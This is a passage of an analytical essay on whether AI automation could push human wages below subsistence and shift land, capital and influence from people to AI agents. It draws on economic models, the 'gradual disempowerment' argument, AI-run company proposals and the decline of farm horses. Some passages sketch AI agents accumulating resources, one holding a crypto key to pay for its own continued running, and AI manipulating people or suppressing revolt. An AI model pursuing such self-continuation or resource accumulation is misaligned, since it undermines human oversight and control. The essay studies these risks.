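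The remaining exception applies if AI agents cannot do without something that requires human work. Suppose every machine needed an hour of inspection each year that only a person could do. Demand for inspectors would then grow with the number of machines, and so would inspectors' pay. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI's need for human help after failures protects people in the same way. Work that only other people value would not have this effect. If people earned money only by selling each other concerts and haircuts, they would have nothing to offer the owners of land and energy in exchange for food.

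Korinek's slides give no proof of the proposition, and the worked example suggests that the part about population needs a further assumption. Wages fall towards zero as machines improve, which is fatal for people who have no other income. But suppose that people own a tenth of the land and never lose it. When machines become ten times as productive, the rent on that land rises so much that the economy supports about 478 people instead of 50. Even if people refused to trade with machines, they could work their own land and support ten. The human population falls to zero only if people's holdings keep shrinking. People therefore don't need to keep all the property to survive, as long as they can keep some of it permanently.

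### Positive wages and a vanishing share

Other economists have reached much more optimistic conclusions about wages by leaving out fixed resources. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit and that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power.

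Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which may include crafts and hospitality. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because automating it is not worth the computing power.

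Wages nevertheless stay above zero, because a person who does a job frees computing power for other uses. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant costs $30 an hour, employers will pay an accountant up to $30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Because wages are limited while total output keeps growing, the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, falls towards zero.

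Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers can now perform about 10^21. If replacing each of 8 billion people took 10^18 operations per second, their combined work would be worth about 10^28. Once computers could perform 10^30, labour would receive less than 1% of income. Restrepo mentions an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54.

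Setting α to 0 in Korinek's equation gives a simple version of the same result. With 100 people and 9,900 machines, each contributing one unit of work, output is 10,000. Each person earns 1, ten times the subsistence level, but the labour share is only 1%. Adding more machines reduces the share further but leaves the wage at 1. If α is 0.5 instead, which makes output depend partly on land, the same people and machines produce only 100, and the wage is 0.005.

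Restrepo also makes the stronger claim that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. He argues that some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. If they would earn more there, the economy is not using their labour efficiently, which contradicts the assumption of competitive markets. So they must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

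Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if output also depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Workers who wanted to farm in the old way would have to pay the new price of land. He thinks the scope for harm is still limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the sum of wages and returns to land would rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the worked example, this holds when people own all of T, and their total income rises from 10 to about 28. The rise does not help a worker who owns no land, or anyone once AI agents own the land.

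Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their response to the paper, question the same assumption, pointing out that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth. To get Restrepo's results, they say, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They are much less certain than he is that workers will gain, partly because today's economy is already partly automated, so the comparison with a world without automation is of little use for predicting what happens next. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop workers being paid what their work is worth.

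Wages might also fall with little warning. In one of Restrepo's scenarios, computing power is plentiful and the only obstacle to automation is finding out how to do each task. Workers whose skills are still scarce may earn large premiums. When AI learns the last task that only they could do, their wage drops immediately to the cost of the computing power that replaces them. High pay in such a trade would show that AI couldn't yet do the work, but it wouldn't help predict whether AI soon could.

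### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Matthew Barnett started a public argument about these questions with an article claiming that AGI could push human wages below the level needed to survive. He reasoned that with a vast number of AI workers, an additional human worker would contribute little. Better technology could raise wages for a while, but he expected progress to eventually reach limits. His claim was only about wages, and he thought people might still live comfortably on investments, welfare payments or charity.

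The usual reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Noah Smith gives an example in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. With a certain amount of computing power, an AI system can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI would produce $1,000 less an hour in medicine than in engineering, so it makes sense to leave medicine to the human.

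This argument depends on a limit that applies only to AI. If computing power is scarce for reasons unrelated to people's needs, such as the difficulty of building chip factories, people can keep both their jobs and their standard of living. Energy is different because people need it too. Suppose the human doctor earns $200 an hour for eight hours, or $1,600 a day. If the land and energy that feed and house her for a day could instead run AI systems producing $3,000 of value, she will have to pay about $3,000 for that land and energy. She can't afford to live on her wages, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

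Smith acknowledges this danger in Noahpinion, and an introduction he added in 2026 makes it the main point. There he describes the economic risk as AI taking so much land and energy that too little is left for people. He expects governments to prevent this, and cites the rising cost of chip factories as evidence that computing power will remain scarce for reasons other than energy.

Tabarrok defends comparative advantage with historical evidence. He says that workers have received 50 to 60% of output for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800. Less skilled workers also became richer while the number of more skilled people they competed with grew enormously. A commenter objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to eat. In a follow-up post, Tabarrok concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed always and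 everywhere. His case for higher wages also depends on technology making workers more productive, and on people spending the wealth AI creates on things other people produce. The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because for those 200 years most machines needed people to operate them, so more machines made workers more valuable. That need not happen once machines can do all the work themselves.

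Dillon writes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output, but does not determine what anyone is paid. He notes that a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, although they have a comparative advantage in something. Restrepo adds that people and AI would not necessarily specialise in different work. In trade theory, a country much larger than its trading partner may produce both goods and so set their relative prices. AI would be the large country, and human wages would follow the cost of computing power.

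### How much the fixed resource matters

Barnett and his critics differ mainly over whether land, energy and other natural resources will limit the economy once AI can do all the work. The economist Philip Trammell makes this clear in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. He finds that, in a simple economy with one kind of labour and one kind of machine, wages reliably fall only under two conditions. Machines must be nearly perfect substitutes for people, and the economy must have decreasing returns to scale, so that doubling both people and machines less than doubles output. Fixed natural resources are an obvious cause of decreasing returns. Barnett replied that he had set out almost exactly these two conditions himself.

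If resources are not a constraint, adding many robots is like increasing the population. More robots produce more output, some of which pays for more tools, so each worker can end up as well equipped as before. The wage might then stay the same, or rise if tools are cheap compared with robots. In a review, Trammell and Korinek also conclude that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

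Trammell considers decreasing returns a weak force at present, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources. The α of 0.5 in the worked example is far higher than that share. In Korinek's model, the wage is inversely proportional to the total amount of work raised to the power α. If α were 0.05, a hundredfold increase in work would reduce the wage by about 21%, compared with 90% when α is 0.5. Halving the wage with an α of 0.05 would take about a millionfold increase in work.

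Landowners' share of income may not stay small. Korinek's equation keeps it constant at α however many machines there are, but Korinek and Stiglitz note that it would rise over time if it were hard to substitute labour and machines for land. Trammell limits his judgement to economies not too far from today's, and an economy doing a million times as much work would be very far from today's.

Wages can also fall without any shortage of natural resources, such as land or energy, if workers lose out in the competition for investment. Trammell gives the example of an economy with two sectors, one run entirely by machines and the other by people using equipment. If technology improves only in the machine sector, investors move their money there, and people are left with less equipment. In a simple case where equipment and labour contribute equally to the human sector's output, doubling the productivity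 of the machine sector halves the wage.

Cheap AI output does not necessarily make land more expensive either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which people buy automated goods, a fixed good such as land, and everything else. Rent rises only if total spending on automated goods falls. Suppose the economy has 100 units of resources besides land, and people spend equal amounts on land and on everything else. If automation reduces the resources going into automated goods from 60 units to 30, total rent rises from 40 to 70. But if automated goods become so attractive that people put 80 units into them, rent falls from 40 to 20. Song has not fitted the model to data, so it does not show which outcome is more likely.

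Land ownership still matters a great deal in Song's model. Once spending on automated goods has settled, each person's share of the land they use is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. The same arithmetic can apply to people and AI agents as two groups. With equal weights, people with 10% of other purchasing power would use half the land if they owned 90% of it, but only 10% if they owned 10%.

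## Could resources pass from people to AI agents without anyone deciding it?

In the worked example, people lost their land because they agreed to sell it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose most of their wealth and influence without any such agreement, and without AI systems seizing anything. Companies, governments and individuals would each make choices that benefited them at the time, and together those choices would leave people with little control. The argument has five premises:

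1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work.
2. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for that work.
3. Companies and states that hold back from using AI lose out to those that do not.
4. Income and influence therefore leave most people.
5. People who have lost income and influence cannot reverse the process.

If the first four are true, existing incentives already commit people to the loss. The fifth is necessary only to show that the loss is irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues think that the process could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, but that people can still intervene.

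### Being needed

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions cannot run without them. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend their wages on what companies sell. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to build schools and avoid provoking revolt. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

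Nobody knows how much people are treated well because they are needed. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on the same problem, gives three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas gave individuals more importance, richer societies could afford to help the poor, and states gained from having a free and educated population. AI would make help even more affordable but would remove the gain from educating people. If moral ideas and wealth were the main reasons, people could lose their jobs without losing much else.

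Kulveit and colleagues also assume that institutions serve people fairly well to begin with, but some evidence from before AI agents existed contradicts this. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. In 1987 the US government dropped its rule that broadcasters must cover public issues fairly, and partisan programmes became very profitable. American schools bought digital devices before anyone had good evidence that they helped children learn. The share of US adults with the weakest reading skills rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

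None of these examples proves that institutions have stopped serving people. Gilens and Page's result concerns disagreements with elites, so most citizens may still get what they want when elites want it too, and falling literacy can have causes outside schools. If the criticism is right, people have less influence left to lose, so AI would be to blame for less of the total loss. But if votes already count for little, people depend more on being needed, and AI threatens that protection. Weak schools and news media would also make it harder for people to notice the problem and agree on a response.

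### Skills that nobody replaces

A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Drago and Laine imagine a system that does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. They expect most companies to keep their existing staff at first and hire fewer juniors. As AI improves, companies would then remove jobs layer by layer, from the bottom up. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this, and that jobs which depend on prestige or personal relationships may last longer.

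Kulveit and colleagues add that people and companies may stop investing in skills before AI can do the work. Suppose that training for a trade costs $80,000 and raises a worker's pay by $10,000 a year, or $300,000 over a 30-year career. A student who expects AI to take over the trade five years after she qualifies would get back only $50,000, so she doesn't train for it. An employer deciding whether to pay for an apprenticeship makes the same calculation. Both have reason to put their money into AI instead, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes AI more necessary.

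In terms of the oak model, the expectation of AI lowers c, the rate at which a trade gains new members, before AI has taken any jobs in it. The trade loses the student even if she is wrong and AI is still decades away.

Shortages can also correct themselves. If so few people train that the extra pay rises to $20,000 a year, a trained worker earns an extra $100,000 over five years, and training is worthwhile again. This correction takes at least as long as the training and requires enough experienced people to teach newcomers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the cycle would work but do not measure it, so they have not shown that it is stronger than the correction.

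### The cost of holding back

A company that insists on having people check every decision will be slower than its rivals and have higher costs. It also has to pay its workers the minimum wage, make social security contributions and follow safety rules, while using AI systems brings few equivalent costs. If companies that delegate to AI grow 5% a year faster than the rest, the rest will halve in relative size every 14 years, and one company's restraint would not stop this.

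A rule that applied to all competitors could stop this transfer, because no company would gain by delegating more to AI than the others. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules as a stopgap. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it. A national rule also applies only within the country that makes it. Countries that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens' influence might fall behind, until the most powerful economies were those where people had the least influence.

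Military competition adds to the pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that a government may look irresponsible if it fails to adopt a superior AI system. But the paper also gives rivals a reason to hold back together, which is that fully autonomous weapons could be even more dangerous than weapons commanded by people they don't trust. Each country could therefore insist that its enemies keep people in command. Arms control has limited dangerous weapons before, so competition does not always force states to adopt whatever is most effective. An agreement on AI would be harder to enforce, because checking whether a person or an AI gave an order is much harder than counting missiles.

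### States that live on oil

Some governments, known as rentier states, already get much of their money from rents on oil or other natural resources rather than from their citizens' work. Drago and Laine argue that such a government has little reason to educate people or listen to them, since it does not need their taxes. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect similar neglect from governments that live on taxes from AI companies.

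They think AI could be worse than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to manage the oil income and staff ministries and armies, and AI could do that work too.

Oil states have a much more mixed record than the Congo example suggests. Drago and Laine themselves quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 and most people there remained in abject poverty. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens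 of Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the Omani figures.

A government's dependence on resources also doesn't reliably predict how it treats people. Drago and Laine say the "intelligence curse" will be taking hold when government revenue looks more like a resource state's than the average rich country's. By their figures, natural resources provide about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and today's rich democracies would start from a similar position. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, including taxes on people's work, so we can't infer from it what a democracy would do if it didn't need workers at all.

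Eibl and Hertog attribute the differences between oil states to what rulers think threatens their power. On this account, people can do well under a government that does not need their taxes if it has reason to fear them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that fear as well, because automated surveillance could detect unrest early and automated security forces would not refuse orders. The oil comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that income from AI would remove one reason for governments to look after people, and that the result would depend on whether people kept other ways to put pressure on their governments.

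### Aristocrats, owners and voters

People might lose influence and still live well. During the industrial revolution, English aristocrats lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the advantages. Kulveit and colleagues cite this example from a 2025 essay by Millidge, who uses it to argue that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. But the aristocrats did not become poor. The industrialists relied on the same courts and property laws as the aristocrats, so they had little reason to abolish those institutions. AI agents that did not depend on human courts would have less reason to respect human property. The example therefore illustrates relative disempowerment but provides little evidence about whether it becomes absolute.

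People who own AI receive its income, however little they work. This is the first of Korinek's exceptions, and it protects only the owners. But even if a small minority owned all the AI, resources would have passed from some people to others, not to AI agents.

AI agents would end up with the resources only if owners also left those resources under the agents' control. This could happen through reinvestment, without anyone intending it. Suppose that AI-run companies hold 1% of the world's capital and reinvest enough of their profits to grow 10% a year, while all other capital grows 3% a year. After 35 years they would hold only 9%, but after 70 years they would hold half, even though nobody had sold anything and the capital outside these companies had grown nearly eightfold.

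The owners could stop this by taking the profits out, but an owner who does so gives up a 10% return and falls behind those who leave theirs in. While the owners can still withdraw the money, the shift is committed only if they keep leaving it in. The shift becomes much harder to reverse if they lose the right to withdraw, or no longer understand the companies well enough to use it.

Voters could tax the income from AI and share out the revenue. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies that people own and AI runs, relies partly on such redistribution. It argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and that a tax might reduce how much AI works by less than it would for people, because AI may not value leisure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who live on government payments have less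 leverage over the government, which gains leverage over them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but an early law would help only if later governments kept it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that every AI system could serve its own user well while the overall result was bad for people, even if the systems warned people that they were losing control. A company's AI adviser could truthfully report that automation was eroding people's influence, and still advise the company to automate because its rivals would. Warnings don't remove such conflicts of interest, and people still emit carbon dioxide after decades of warnings from climate scientists.

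*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how people might keep control of the things they care about without controlling AI directly. A patient controls what happens to her body if she can refuse an operation, even though she could not perform it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests in dealings too fast for people to follow. The patient's control depends on hospitals respecting her refusal, and both approaches would likewise need institutions that enforced people's decisions.

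### Would people let it happen?

People can keep the right to switch off an AI system but lose the practical ability to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes organisations that have legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it but no workable alternative. For example, a hospital might dismiss the staff who can schedule operations by hand. It then could not switch off its AI scheduler without cancelling operations. The paper treats this as avoidable, because organisations can keep independent backups, retain skilled staff and practise the changeover. But these precautions cost money every year, so competition gives organisations a reason to cut them.

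In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios do not explain why people would let the process continue. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* alongside a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. Both scenarios include feedback that speeds up the process but none that slows it down. In his view, they treat people as onlookers who neither organise nor fight back.

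Jedlička points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may act before it does. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

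He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. So a loss in one country might not spread to all of them. Early decisions can also have lasting effects, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies in 1846 by choosing a standard track width. Early rules on AI could similarly determine how much control people keep.

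People's feelings about AI could lead them to resist it or to defend it. Many people resist when they feel something is limiting their freedom, but they can also become attached to machines. In one study that Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. He imagines a divided society in which people whose jobs or relationships depend on AI defend it, while people who have lost out want to stop it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern it.

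Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons why resistance might fail. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, AI could manipulate people, and automated security forces could suppress a revolt. But the last two apply mainly once AI is already powerful, so they don't explain why people would fail to act earlier, while they could still strike and their votes still counted. Jedlička is right that this is a gap in the argument.

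But Jedlička's examples do not show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that people could still lose control permanently. His critique is therefore stronger evidence against a smooth decline than against a bad outcome.

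Unlike the native plants of California, people can respond to a forecast of their own extinction. A projection that assumes present conditions will continue is less reliable for people, because it may lead them to change those conditions. But they may respond too late. The people who sold their land in the worked example felt no loss of income for 20 years. If living standards hold up in the same way while AI agents gain resources, most people may have little reason to protest until they have lost much of their power to do so.

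### What an AI agent can own today

Some lawmakers have reacted in advance, as Jedlička would expect. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 US states where lawmakers have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, the status of having rights and duties. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bans. The bans change little for now, because US law did not recognise AI systems as legal persons before them. Their main effect is to stop judges from doing so in future.

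An AI agent in the United States cannot own a house or make a contract in its own right. It can use property that belongs to a person or company. If it rents computing power, it generally does so through somebody's account, and the account holder owes the bill.

Cryptocurrency lets an AI agent control money whether or not it is the legal owner of that money. Anyone who has the private key to a digital wallet can spend the money in it, so an agent with the key can hold and send money without a bank account. AIXBT, an agent that posts on the social network X, was an early example, although agents of its generation still needed some help from people. A court could rule that the money belonged to the agent's developer, but the ruling would have little effect if nobody knew who the developer was. If a supplier of computing power accepted cryptocurrency without checking its customers, the agent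 could also pay to keep itself running.

Companies offer AI agents a legal route to resources. A company is a legal person that can own property, and the bans leave open whether an AI agent may run one. A 2023 essay in *Science* argued that the law in several US states does not clearly prevent this, even with no human in charge. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna decides what to stock and what to charge. Luna also hires human employees, so it has taken over the manager's decisions but still needs people to work for it.

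John Nay, a co-author of the *Science* essay and the head of the company Norm Ai, is working with the state of Delaware on a new kind of company for AI agents to manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe their own proposal in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. An "artificial intelligence company" could own and sell property, take on debts and go to court at its AI agent's direction. Its single owner, a person or another organisation, would have to provide enough capital. The company would keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. It could not go into banking. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it, and the programme would end after 30 months.

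As of 19 November 2026, the plan was still a draft that nobody had introduced in Delaware's legislature, according to Quinn. It would also exempt many of the records that companies submit to regulators from public information requests, making it harder for outsiders to see how much AI-run companies owned. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan in a letter of 26 October.

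Argentina is considering something similar. President Javier Milei outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026). In July, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The bill had not become law by late September, when *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026) reported experts' warnings that it would let AI cause harm with impunity.

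The two proposals differ most in who pays for harm. Suppose an AI-run company has $100,000 and causes $1 million of damage. In Delaware, the owner would normally owe nothing more, and the victims would bear the other $900,000, unless the owner had failed to provide enough capital or had used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. Under the Argentine bill as Stanciuc describes it, the promoter's liability would have no such limit, which would give the promoter a strong reason to keep checking what the agent does.

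Outside such schemes, responsibility falls on the people and companies behind an AI system, though it can be hard to prove that any of them was at fault. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection to making the agent itself responsible, which is that a court cannot punish something with no money to lose and no body to imprison. AI Frontiers replies that an agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might influence it, but a court could take them away only if the agent already held them.

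Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that letting AI systems hold resources would make people safer. They say current law encourages people and AI systems to disempower or destroy each other, because each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though conflict would badly harm both. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, both sides could gain from repeated small trades and would have more to lose from a fight.

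In Korinek's model, however, people end up worse off once machines own enough of the land. Giving AI agents property rights could therefore make a violent conflict less likely while committing people to a slow loss. AI Frontiers acknowledges that AI agents might use such rights to accumulate wealth and political power at people's expense. It suggests limits such as barring them from voting, holding bank accounts or trading on the stock market, rather than a complete ban on legal personhood.

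## What happened to working horses when engines replaced them

Working horses owned nothing and lived only as long as they were useful to their owners. In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used their decline to warn about what machines might do to workers. American farms had about 24 million horses and mules in 1910 and about 3 million by 1960. Officials counted the animals every year, including foals, so the record can show whether the loss was committed before it was visible.

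### Two false alarms

Twice before, a new technology had seemed likely to make many horses redundant. From about 1750, canals spread across England, and a horse towing a boat could move about 50 times as much as it could in a cart. Cheap transport led people to send many more goods, so the demand for horses held steady or grew, although some observers had expected transport to need far fewer of them.

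Railways seemed a more serious threat. In 1831 the owner of a coach service foresaw "annihilation", and he was right about long-distance coaches. The number running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Each earlier invention took over one of the horse's jobs but created more work in others. At first, petrol engines seemed likely to do the same. A tractor company's 1915 booklet assured farmers that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs.

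### Foals first, working horses last

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). It had fallen 71% by 1950 and 85% by 1956. In late 1959 it was 2.96 million, 89% below the peak (US Bureau of the Census, 1959 farm census, table *Horses and Mules*).

Breeding declined earlier, as federal estimates for each January show (in millions):

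| January | Foals under one year | Animals of working age (three or over) | All horses and mules | Tractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 2.36 | 19.6 | 26.5 | 0.04 |
| 1918 | 2.08 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 0.09 |
| 1920 | 1.61 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 0.25 |
| 1923 | 0.96 | 20.7 | 24.0 | 0.43 |
| 1930 | 0.57 | 17.3 | 19.1 | 0.92 |
| 1940 | 0.75 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| 1950 | 0.17 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 3.6 |

The number of foals peaked in January 1916, the total number of animals in 1918, and the number of working animals in 1923. By then, the number of foals had fallen by 59%.

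*The Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927), a circular for Missouri farmers, explained the delay. A horse took about four years to reach working age, so many young animals kept starting work after breeding had declined. In the early 1920s, about 1.5 million working animals died or left farms each year. The foals born in 1920 were the first group too small to replace these losses, so the number of working animals could keep growing until those foals came of age.

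Frame's figures also give a rough estimate of the committed loss. In 1926 there were 34 foals for every 1,000 horses and mules, down from 88 in 1910, and he reasoned that the average lifespan could not exceed about 17 years. If the number of births had stayed the same, every 1,000 animals would eventually have dwindled to at most 34 × 17, or about 580. The national total of 22 million would therefore have fallen to 12.7 million or fewer unless farmers bred more.

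The total fell to 12.7 million in 1944. The close match with the estimate is partly luck, because births fell further and then recovered during the 1930s. Births then fell again in the 1940s, so the total kept falling well below that level. The estimate correctly predicted a large loss, but conditions kept getting worse, so the final loss was twice as large as estimated.

Tractors can't explain why breeding started to decline, because in 1916 farms had only 37,000 of them and almost 20 million working animals. Cities gave up their horses before farms did. The number of horses and mules off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920, and one estimate for 1925 is only 380,000. Breeders were therefore losing city customers while the number of horses and mules on farms was still growing. Frame also blamed the farm depression that began in 1921 and a horse-price cycle of about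 22 years.

### The warning that experts misread

Much of the fall in breeding did not appear in official statistics. *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a bulletin from the US Department of Agriculture, reported 63 foals per 1,000 animals in 1924, the same ratio as in the 1920 census, probably because the department had assumed that it had not changed. Frame, who used reports from 30,000 farms, put the ratio at 39.

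Some experts knew about the fall and still drew the wrong conclusion. In Minnesota, Peters (1923), in *The Colt as a Profitable Farm Product*, noted that the number of foals had dropped every year since 1917 and that old horses were dying faster than young ones replaced them. He advised farmers to start breeding again because he expected a shortage to raise prices. Frame was similarly hopeful in 1927. Both accepted that engines had permanently taken some of the horses' work, but they thought the losses would level off. This fitted half a century of price records, in which low prices had always led to less breeding and then to higher prices.

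Peters also described how the decline reinforced itself. He estimated that keeping a stallion for hire was profitable only if the owner collected at least 40 fees of $20. As farmers bred fewer mares, owners gave up their stallions, and in many parts of Minnesota farmers who still wanted good foals could not find a suitable stallion. But the decline in breeding could still be reversed. When tractor sales slumped in the Depression, breeding picked up, and the number of foals rose from about 460,000 in 1932 to 810,000 in 1938. This was still too few to stop the total number of horses from falling.

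### Why the change looked slow

Anyone visiting American farms would have thought tractors were spreading slowly. In 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. Four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules.

One reason was that early tractors could do only some of the work. They could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could do both. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

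Many farmers kept their old horses out of affection after buying a tractor, which also slowed the change. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. By 1956 the share was 49%, and these animals were slaughtered mostly for dog and cat food.

Tractors also made horses cheaper. The real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, which made it more attractive to keep using horses. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped horses they had taken as trade-ins to the South, where the supply of cheap animals helped delay the adoption of tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that earlier studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors because they compared the two while competition from tractors was pushing horse prices down.

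Deciding whether to raise a new horse required a different calculation from deciding whether to keep a grown one. Suppose it costs $100 to raise a foal to working age and a grown horse sells for $70. Raising one loses $30, but a farmer who already has a grown horse has no reason to get rid of it as long as its work is worth more than its feed and care. Horses can therefore keep working on most farms for years after raising new ones stops being worthwhile.

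Olmstead and Rhode estimated the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. This ratio is similar to Tobin's q, which compares an asset's market price with the cost of reproducing it. A lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7 to 9%.

Animals still supplied 60% of the pulling power on farms in 1930. But from the mid-1920s on, they made up only 15 to 30% of the power farmers added each year, except at the lowest point of the Depression. Farmers' new investment had shifted to tractors about a decade before tractors supplied most of the power.

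Late in the decline, the remaining horses and mules did less work than their numbers would imply. Csorba reports that about a third of farms still used them for at least one day of farm work in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year.

### Losing a role without losing a resource

Engines ran on fuel, so they did not take the horses' food or need the land that grew it. A grown horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and land growing feed for horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. It fell to 65 million acres by 1930 and 5 million by 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930.

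Working horses lost their role to engines. There was still more than enough land to feed them, but its owners no longer had a reason to use it for that. The native plants of California instead lost a resource, the ground they needed, to invading grasses.

The two kinds of loss need different protections. More good ground would help a native plant, but more farmland would not have saved the horses, which would have needed either work that engines couldn't do or a claim to some of the land. If people lost their role in the same way, producing more energy and food would not by itself ensure that they received any of it.

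Cheaper feed could not keep horses in work, partly because feed was only one of the costs of keeping them. Someone had to look after a horse even on days when it did no work. By one official estimate, tractors saved American farmers 1.7 billion hours of work in 1944 compared with the years around 1920, and 760 million of those hours would have been spent caring for animals.

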